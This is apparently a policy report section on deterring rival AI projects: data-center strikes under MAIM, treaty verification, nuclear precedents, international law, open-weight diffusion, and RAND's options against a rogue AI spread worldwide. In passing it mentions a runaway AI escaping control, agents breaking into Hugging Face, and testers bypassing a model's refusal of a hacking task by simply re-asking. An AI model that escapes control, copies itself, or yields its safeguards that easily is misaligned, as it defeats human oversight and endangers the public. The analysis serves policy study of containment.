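A government can switch off a data center at home, but it may have to threaten force to stop one abroad. Both Yudkowsky's treaty and MAIM depend on other countries believing such threats. A government that thinks a threat is a bluff will keep building, and the country that made the threat must then use force or back down.

### What a credible threat needs

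Deterrence means making an action look too costly to be worth taking. A threat to strike a data center is credible only if four things are true:

- Both governments can recognize the red line, the limit whose crossing would bring a strike.
- The government making the threat can tell when its rival has crossed that line.
- A strike would stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
- The government making the threat would accept the likely retaliation.

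A simple model relates a strike's chance of success to the cost of retaliation. Let *q* be the chance that a strike really stops the project, *H* the harm it would prevent, and *K* the expected cost of retaliation. Striking pays only if

*q* × *H* > *K*

Suppose *H* is 100 and *K* is 30. The strike is then worthwhile if *q* is above 0.3. If the rival builds backup sites that cut *q* to 0.2, the expected benefit falls to 20, which is less than the harm from retaliation. The rival can do the same calculation, so it can ignore the threat even if none of its buildings are defended.

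It would not take many backup sites. If an attack on any one site had a 90% chance of success, and the project could carry on from any site that survived, an attacker would have about a 73% chance of stopping a project with three sites. With twelve sites the chance would be 28%, too low for the strike to pay. (This treats each attack as independent.)

The rival has to guess *H* and *K*, because they depend on what the other government fears. A government convinced that a foreign project would kill everyone might put *H* at 1,000, and would then strike at any *q* above 3%. But its threat will deter the rival only if the rival believes the government is that frightened.

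Even if the rival believes the threat, it may not halt its AI program. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. Suppose success is worth 100 to the rival and a strike has an 80% chance of stopping it. Halting gets the rival nothing, while continuing gives it a 20% chance of gaining 100. It will therefore continue unless being struck would do it more than 25 in harm beyond the loss of the program.

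Some of that extra cost is the money spent on wrecked hardware. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence and concludes that the rest would probably have to come from attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such attacks are much more likely to lead to a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja also count the rival's spending on protection, and doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected sabotage to keep escalating.

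### A red line both sides can recognize

A nuclear attack is easy to recognize. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list this clarity among seven features that made nuclear deterrence succeed, and find no equivalent in AI. A company can move toward superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. Strategists call this "salami slicing".

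Hendrycks and Khoja's proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis objects that a government that waited for one would be reacting as late as possible. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because training a model to be a better programmer usually makes it better at AI research too. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training.

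Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. They defend vague lines by citing laws that require "reasonable" behavior, which influence people without defining exactly what is reasonable. As another example, Delaney points out that nobody has specified what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

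Ambiguity probably works less well for AI than for the cited cases. A country can easily avoid coming close to an attack on the American power grid, because it has no peaceful reason to do anything similar. AI companies train more capable models as their normal business, so they would constantly be moving toward a threshold that nobody had specified.

Exact red lines have drawbacks too. Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that an opponent can safely go up to a precise line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance and don't always follow through.

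An American threat that people only half believed got rid of most of Syria's chemical weapons, but it didn't end their use. In August 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and he asked Congress to approve a strike but never ordered one. Critics said this damaged American credibility. But while a strike still seemed possible, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons. It later used chemical weapons again, and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017.

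### Seeing a rival cross the line

Satellites can find a large data center but not a better training method. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could watch chips and buildings closely and still misjudge a rival's progress. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which surprised senior American officials because its developers achieved so much with comparatively little hardware.

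Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was only a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had superintelligence. Governments have made both mistakes about other weapons. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that no longer existed. In 1991 inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear program far larger than foreign intelligence agencies had realized.

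The number of developers also makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China for now because security at American companies is so poor, although China's leading companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts. Spying could itself cause a confrontation, since the target can't tell whether a spy is watching a project or stealing from it.

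Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose demanding them under threat of sabotage, but Abecassis considers this circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it can get them only if its rival already believes the threat. He thinks the state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the AI project, but he knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

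Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' computer systems. They also argue that poor visibility into rivals' progress would be a problem in any race to superintelligence. Even so, it weakens MAIM's threat, because a rival that thinks it can hide its progress has little reason to fear a response.

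### Whether a strike would stop the project

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers track a model's performance throughout training, so they may notice interference early, and they can restore the last good copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. An AI project may also use several kinds of chips owned by several companies, which makes it harder for a single attack to disable them all.

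Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles stopped development. The sample is small, and the results partly reflect what the games' designers assumed about sabotage.

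Rapid growth in the supply of chips also shortens the delay an attack causes. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute and expects to have 200 in a year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the chip factories survive and deliver the 100 new units on schedule. A year after the attack, the country has 110 units and is about ten months behind schedule. If its stock would otherwise have kept doubling every year, after two years it has 310 units instead of 400 and is only about four months behind. To cause a longer delay, an attacker would have to cut off the supply of new chips as well, or keep attacking.

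The target's government could also give most of the surviving compute to one company. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had compute equal to roughly 14% of the American total in December 2025. If an attack destroyed 80% of American AI compute and the government gave OpenAI 90% of the remainder, the company would have 18% of the original total, more than it started with. Its research might speed up, even though its customers and competitors would suffer badly.

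Even in simulations of much larger attacks, including repeated ones and attacks on the chip industry, the delay is only a few years. These simulations assume that the target keeps spending as planned, but private investors might stop funding data centers after a foreign power bombed them. Such a campaign would be harder for China than for the United States, because China would have to hit more sites, farther from home, and it relies on some of the same foreign chips as the United States.

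A few years might be enough for MAIM, which is meant only to buy time. Its supporters also count subtler measures as sabotage. One of them, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, said stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A threat to steal weights is probably the easiest to believe, since spies steal secrets all the time. But if the danger is that the AI might escape human control, a second copy in another country increases that danger.

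It is uncertain whether quieter sabotage will keep working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a state could sabotage the same rival repeatedly. Hackers often can't reuse a way into a system because the victim finds the flaw and fixes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

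### What the striker would risk

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either could respond to a strike on its data centers with a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than sabotage an American data center.

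Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to show that vague threats can deter. They are probably right, but their example also counts against MAIM. If fear of an American response has kept rivals from shutting down the American power grid, it may also keep them from shutting down American data centers.

The risk of a small attack is harder to judge. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that a nuclear threat can work even if it is unlikely to be carried out, because nobody wants to take even a small chance of catastrophe. Such a threat protects a country against a campaign of missile strikes, but some acts of sabotage are too minor or too hard to trace to bring a nuclear response. A rival would therefore believe a threat of sabotage more readily than a threat of missile strikes, but sabotage would do less to stop an AI project.

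Retaliation in kind might not worry a country that was losing the AI race. Mueller and his RAND colleagues compare the exchange to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if each destroyed half of the other's, the United States would lose far more. This makes a Chinese threat somewhat more credible and an American one somewhat less so.

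A government would also weigh the consequences of a strike against what it thinks the strike would prevent. James Fearon, in his chapter of the same collection, argues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. A country can protect its nuclear forces with decoys, unpredictable movements and systems cut off from outside networks, and an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a foreign superintelligence could not simply conquer a nuclear power, and *H* is much lower than MAIM assumes. His argument concerns AI that a government controls, so it is less reassuring about a runaway AI.

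Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Chinese leaders might not want to attack at all. They could let the Americans pay for the breakthrough, copy it and try to put it to better use, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Whether the threat is believed also depends on custom. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard training an AI as legitimate and a missile strike on a data center as outrageous, while MAIM requires them to take almost the opposite view. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but nuclear deterrence developed after two cities had been destroyed, and governments would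 need to change their minds about AI before any comparable disaster.

### Whether the threat would make war more likely

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the RAND critique and proposes an alternative to MAIM. He doesn't think either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He worries more about what would happen if both tried to make the threat real.

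Each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither would know when the critical moment had come. Each would also know that a rival that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent any attack. A country would therefore have reason to hide its progress and hurry through the last stage, and its rival would have reason to strike early. Mazarr and his colleagues called the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

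Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backward. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither gained anything by going first. MAIM depends on both countries being able to strike first successfully.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame such pressures on the race, and they have a point, since a secret rivalry would be tense under any doctrine. But if both governments publicly prepared to attack and built up the forces to do it, each would have a new reason to expect an attack. No two countries have tried this arrangement, so whether inspections and hotlines would outweigh that added risk is a matter of judgment.

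Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. In the model, this means *H* would never exceed the damage from retaliation at any one time.

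Mazarr's plan would be much weaker if AI systems began to improve one another very quickly, because a promise not to attack is hard to keep when survival seems to be at stake. Mueller similarly says of reassurance in general that governments can break promises as easily as they can fail to carry out threats. He also notes that a country can't both protect its data centers as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rivals.

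### What earlier attacks achieved

States have attacked foreign projects that frightened them before. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs.

| Attack | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but its weapons effort grew | Pursued a bomb in secret by enriching uranium |
| Israel's strike on Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate |
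| Stuxnet's damage to Iran's centrifuges, about 2009–2010 | Disputed; up to two years by American officials' estimates | Replaced the centrifuges and installed more |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Early American estimates ranged from months to about two years | Attacked Israel and an American base, then suspended cooperation with inspectors |

In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that French companies were building near Baghdad, before it began operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no firm weapons program at the time, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one. By the late 1980s thousands of people were working on it, mostly at sites unknown to foreign governments. The program ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. The attack prevented Iraq from using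 Osirak to make a bomb, but it may have led Iraq to try another method that was harder to detect.

The Syrian case is the clearest success. The reactor was a single building, and Syria depended on North Korean help that it could not easily replace. Syria apparently never tried again, though it was in civil war from 2011. Israel didn't publicly admit to the attack until 2018, which made retaliation less likely because President Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened. But an attack that nobody admits to does little to make the next threat believable.

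Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges without killing anyone. Obama administration officials thought it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, while outside experts noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered. Western officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Sabotage may have allowed some more time for those talks, but sanctions probably did more to bring about the agreement.

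The June 2025 attacks were far larger. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, and nine days later the United States hit three nuclear sites, including one deep inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment was that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Afterward international inspectors could not verify where it was. Like a file of model weights, the uranium was small compared with the plant that produced it, and someone could have moved it.

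The conflict continued after the strikes. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Its response also harmed countries that had not launched the attack. By the end of April the fighting had given way to what Tom's Hardware called an uneasy truce.

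None of these targets had nuclear weapons. States facing more dangerous opponents have usually held back. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and raised the idea with the Soviet Union, but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Thirty years later the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor, but it feared a war that might devastate Seoul and negotiated a freeze instead. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

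Ukraine's October 2026 attack on Yandex's data centers shows that a nuclear power may lose such buildings without responding with nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than four years, so the attack added little to the risk either country faced. The history suggests that a threat to strike a small country's only large AI site would be quite believable, but a peacetime threat between the United States and China would be much less so.

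### The law on the use of force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data center could therefore be breaking international law even if it never attacked.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force to deal with a threat to international peace. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, so the Council could not authorize a strike on a data center in any of those countries over that country's objection. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

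Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it is attacked. Under the usual test, the need for self-defense must be immediate and overwhelming and leave no time for other measures. This test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. A high-level panel advising the UN took a similar view in 2004 and said that a state worried about a more distant danger should go to the Security Council. As Mueller summarizes it, striking just before an enemy does may be legal, but a merely preventive war usually isn't.

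Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government would struggle to show that one was about to follow. Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotage as self-defense, but this requires treating a bid for dominance as an act of war, which few lawyers would currently accept. The argument is even harder to make when the threat is runaway AI, since the country hosting the project may not intend to harm anyone and could be the first victim.

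Using cyber sabotage instead of missiles may not avoid the legal problem. The Tallinn Manual, a NATO-sponsored study of how international law applies to cyber conflict, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment. It is less certain that secretly spoiling a training run would count. Even in a lawful war, attackers may aim only at military targets and must not cause excessive harm to civilians, which could rule out striking a data center that also serves hospitals.

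The law has had a limited effect on what states do. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's 1981 attack but imposed no sanctions. A government that struck illegally could still lose the support of allies whose bases or intelligence it needs, which adds to *K*. Leaders who truly feared extinction would probably strike anyway.

### Whether a treaty would make the threat more credible

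A treaty would help most by defining the red line. The draft by Scher and colleagues states its limits as numbers of operations and chips, which both sides can recognize. Abecassis wants deterrence to apply earlier, to advanced chipmaking or to the concentration of chips in data centers, so that governments don't have to guess how close a model is to superintelligence. Inspectors would make violations easier to see. The treaty draft's rule that large clusters must be in declared places would leave fewer hidden backup sites and so raise *q*.

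A treaty that banned only military AI would be harder to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that requires military systems to be visibly different from civilian ones. The MIRI draft avoids some of this difficulty by counting chips and computation regardless of their purpose, but its inspectors would still see much that governments want to hide.

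A disadvantage of an early red line is that the first country to exceed a low training cap will probably not have endangered anyone. If the breach has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster worth 1,000, *H* is only 10. With *K* at 30, a strike would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. Treaty members could reply that *H* should include the survival of the treaty, because other countries would copy an unpunished violation. Governments do sometimes fight to preserve a rule, but a rival might well bet that they wouldn't do so over one training run.

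Clear evidence of a violation does not guarantee a military response. North Korea expelled international inspectors at the end of 2002, which gave other governments nearly four years' warning before its first nuclear test. They responded with talks and sanctions but did not attack.

A treaty could reduce the danger of retaliation by making a strike a joint act. A small country that defied the United States and China together would have no great power to protect it, and the members' promise not to retaliate would make a wider war less likely. Members could also agree in advance to let others use force on their territory, though lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count if the member's government objected at the time of the strike. The treaty could not bind a country that had never signed it, and where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails.

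None of this would restrain the United States or China much if either broke the treaty. The violator would still have its nuclear weapons, and its earlier promise not to retaliate would be worth little. Those two countries have acquired more than four fifths of the world's AI compute since 2022, so the treaty's threat of force would be least believable where most of the chips are.

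## Would a shutdown work once capable AI is widely spread?

Shutdown orders, strikes and threats of strikes all require knowing which buildings to target. As capable AI spreads to more people, organizations and places, a process called diffusion, the number of those buildings grows, and at some point nobody could identify them all.

Model weights spread fastest, because anyone can download a published file. Chips spread more slowly, since factories have to make them and owners have to power them. The know-how to train a capable model spreads through papers, shared code and researchers who change jobs.

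What a shutdown can still achieve depends on what has spread. If thousands of people already have the weights of a dangerous model, closing the data center where it was trained changes little. If only the know-how has spread, governments can still prevent the next large training run by controlling the chips. Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other machines, but weights already spread widely without self-copying because many developers publish them.

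### How far open-weight models trail the best

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

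Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking, the skill that matters most to a government worried about an AI that spreads. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models in mid-2026 and put them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. By October its successor, GLM-5.3, was still 6 to 7 months behind on a different set of tests, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

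Estimates of how far a given model is behind the frontier can differ a good deal. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind overall, while the British institute found it 5 months behind on short hacking tasks.

Published tests may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

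These figures compare open models with ones that companies have released. A runaway AI might well begin as an unreleased research model, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly did, and its lead over open models could be longer. A longer lead would make a shutdown more likely to work, because nobody else would have a comparable model yet.

Once a developer publishes a model, the lead is permanently lost. AISI notes that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

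These models can already do some damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. If officials decided that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous, they could order its Chinese developer, Z.ai, to stop offering it, but anyone who had already downloaded it could still run it.

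Governments could slow this kind of spread by restricting the publication of model weights. US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla favors open models, and its report emphasizes benefits such as a public Swiss model and crop diagnosis on farmers' phones in East Africa. A ban would have put some of those benefits at risk and would not have affected models already published abroad.

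### What ordinary hardware can run

A published model is harder to stop if it runs on machines that millions of people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

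The lag did not get longer in 2026, judging by one well-known index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes* (Tunguz) reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 by August. That model has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, compared with GLM-5.2's 753 billion. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, its weights take up about 14 gigabytes and fit easily on a gaming chip. As far as this index can measure, hobbyists therefore had access to a level of capability about five months after March, when only the leading companies had reached it.

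Better models account for much of this. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, but the best model's score on the same index rose from 10 to 47. Even if a government froze the world's supply of personal computers, those computers would still run more capable AI every year.

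The largest open models need much more memory. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take 18 H100s, which would cost about $560,000. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let an owner keep 16 chips outside a monitored facility, slightly fewer than the 18 needed. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer of them would be enough.

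A criminal gang or a university could afford such a cluster, but most users would find it easier to rent. Some of the open models in Epoch AI's capability data, for example, ran on the servers of Fireworks and Together, two American companies that host models. A government could order hosting companies to stop running a particular open model, which would cut off most users, though not the most determined ones.

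### Chips outside the largest sites

In September 2026, more than half of the world's AI compute was outside the sites that Epoch AI had catalogued. Smuggling scatters chips further, as does the shift toward inference, which companies can run at smaller sites closer to their customers. A list of sites also goes out of date quickly, because the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

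Some companies want to put data centers in orbit, where solar panels could power them almost continuously. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100, and Google said it would launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. These plans are at an early stage. Matching the power capacity of Colossus 2 would take about 12,500 satellites supplying 100 kilowatts each.

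An orbital data center has no grid connection to cut, and officials cannot enter it. But governments and hobbyists track satellites, and the operator can send commands to switch off the computers. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A law like the AI Kill Switch Act, which puts duties on the company that offers a model, could work as well in orbit as on the ground, as long as the company still controlled its satellites. If the company had lost control of them, a government would have few options, and blowing them apart would create debris that endangers other satellites.

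Underground data centers already exist. Norway's Olivia supercomputer, which opened in 2025 inside a former mine, has 304 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which give it roughly one five-thousandth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Olivia is publicly known, and the mine protects its chips much better against missiles than against an order to the power company to cut off electricity.

### Training across scattered sites

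Training a large model usually requires chips that are close together, because they have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let separate sites train independently for a while and then combine their results, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. If these methods worked at every scale, a ban on large clusters would no longer prevent large training runs.

So far they have worked only for models well below the frontier. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

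6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, took about 12 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about a thousand times as much, though the Grok 4 estimate is speculative. Still, Covenant-72B took about half the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations, which is far above the level at which the treaty would require inspectors' approval. Inspectors would have had trouble finding participants who used rented or privately owned machines in many places.

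Large companies can split training between data centers. Microsoft, for example, has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can train the same model. Shutting down one site would slow a training run without necessarily ending it. But a government could easily find both sites, and one order to Microsoft could cover them.

### The spread of know-how

A company that knows how others trained a good model can often train a similar one with much less computation. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a capability score of 148, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

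Followers save even more on experiments. Most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A follower can skip many of those experiments if someone publishes the results. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a tenth of the computation used for Meta's Llama 3, the next-best open model at the time, and described three of its techniques in the V3 paper.

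By Scher and colleagues' figures, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take 5.8 times as long on one chip, or about ten weeks on a thousand. They estimate that intelligence agencies might or might not find a cluster of that size. A cluster of 100 chips would be much easier to hide, but the run would take almost two years. As training methods improve, the smallest cluster that could train a comparable model will shrink until it is very hard to detect.

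### How much time a shutdown buys

Suppose a training run would have used all of the world's AI compute for three months, and a shutdown removes 90% of that compute. On the remaining tenth, the run would take ten times as long, or 30 months. But Epoch AI estimates that training methods become three times as efficient each year. If the developer can adopt each improvement as it arrives, the run would take about 14 months.

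To work this out for other cases, let *D* be the original length of the run in years, *f* the share of compute that remains, and *g* the yearly improvement in efficiency. After *t* years the remaining machines do useful work at a rate of *f* × *gᵗ*, and the run ends when the total reaches *D*. That takes

*T* = ln(1 + (*D* / *f*) × ln *g*) / ln *g*

years. With *D* at 0.25, *f* at 0.1 and *g* at 3, *T* is 1.2 years. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

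| Assumption about the remaining tenth | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|
| Training methods do not improve | 30 months |
| Efficiency triples each year, but the developer cannot change methods after starting | 22 months, including 11 months of waiting for better methods |
| Efficiency triples each year, and the developer adopts improvements during the run | 14 months |
| Efficiency improves sixfold each year | 11 months |
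| Efficiency triples, and the remaining compute also grows 2.5-fold each year | 11 months |

The sixfold figure is also an Epoch AI estimate, based on how capable models have been for a given amount of training. The run would have taken about three months without a shutdown, so in the 14-month case the shutdown delays it by a little less than a year.

If methods keep improving, a more thorough shutdown adds less time than the cut in compute suggests. Removing 99% of the compute would stretch the run to 300 months if methods did not improve, but to only about 37 months if efficiency tripled every year. Anyone who orders a shutdown to gain time therefore has to restrain research too, or use the time quickly.

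The first four rows leave out new chips, which would shorten the delay as they would after an attack. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that pace, deliveries to sites outside the shutdown would replace the missing 90% in about eight months.

The calculation also assumes a training run that uses every AI chip in the world, which nobody has attempted. OpenAI had about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a company that gathered all of the remaining tenth could complete a run of OpenAI's size without delay. But the remaining chips would have many owners in many countries, and getting them to work together could take longer than the training.

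The rate of improvement might change as well. Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a shutdown should slow their progress. But AI systems that can do research might speed it up, and they would still be running on some of the remaining chips.

A shutdown gains less time against models that already exist. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power, because newer chips are better suited to the work. At that rate, losing 90% of this capacity would return it to its level about 18 months earlier. But the remaining capacity would run today's agents, which are much more capable than the agents of that time. They would also get cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls fivefold to tenfold each year.

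### RAND's study of a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

A government might discover a runaway AI only after it had copied itself around the world. Vermeer assumes such a case in his November 2025 paper for RAND, with an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. He considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He excludes cutting power to data centers because it is too local, and missile strikes on power or computing infrastructure because they are too difficult to carry out globally.

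That left three options. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion in space, which can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. The second is a global internet shutdown, meant to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The third is specialized AI tools that would either compete with the rogue system for computing resources or find and delete its copies.

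| Option | Feasibility | Harm to everyone else | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Perhaps possible against one country's data centers; worldwide coverage would take a great many nuclear weapons | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Highly uncertain, and impossible to settle without trying it |
| Internet shutdown | Very difficult without help from companies and governments abroad | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and other essential services | Probably incomplete; it might contain the AI but would not remove it |
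| Specialized AI tools | Speculative; nobody has built them | Less than the other two, unless people lose control of the tools | Uncertain, though relatively more promising |

Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. Other countries could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse might also harm people more than the AI, because people would need electricity and computers to fight whatever remained of it. If officials know which sites to target, he thinks a less destructive measure, such as cutting power to a group of data centers or a region, would probably be better.

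An internet shutdown has a similar drawback, because responders would have to find and remove every copy of the AI without using the internet. The network also has so many alternative routes that a shutdown would probably slow traffic without stopping it. Vox, reporting on the research, quoted Vermeer's complaint that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without working out how they would function.

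Unlike the other options, the AI tools could let defenders use whole data centers against a rogue system, which might have to scrounge for computing power on many separate machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. But Vermeer doubts that people could make a hunting AI independent enough to win and still be sure of controlling it, so it might become a second runaway AI.

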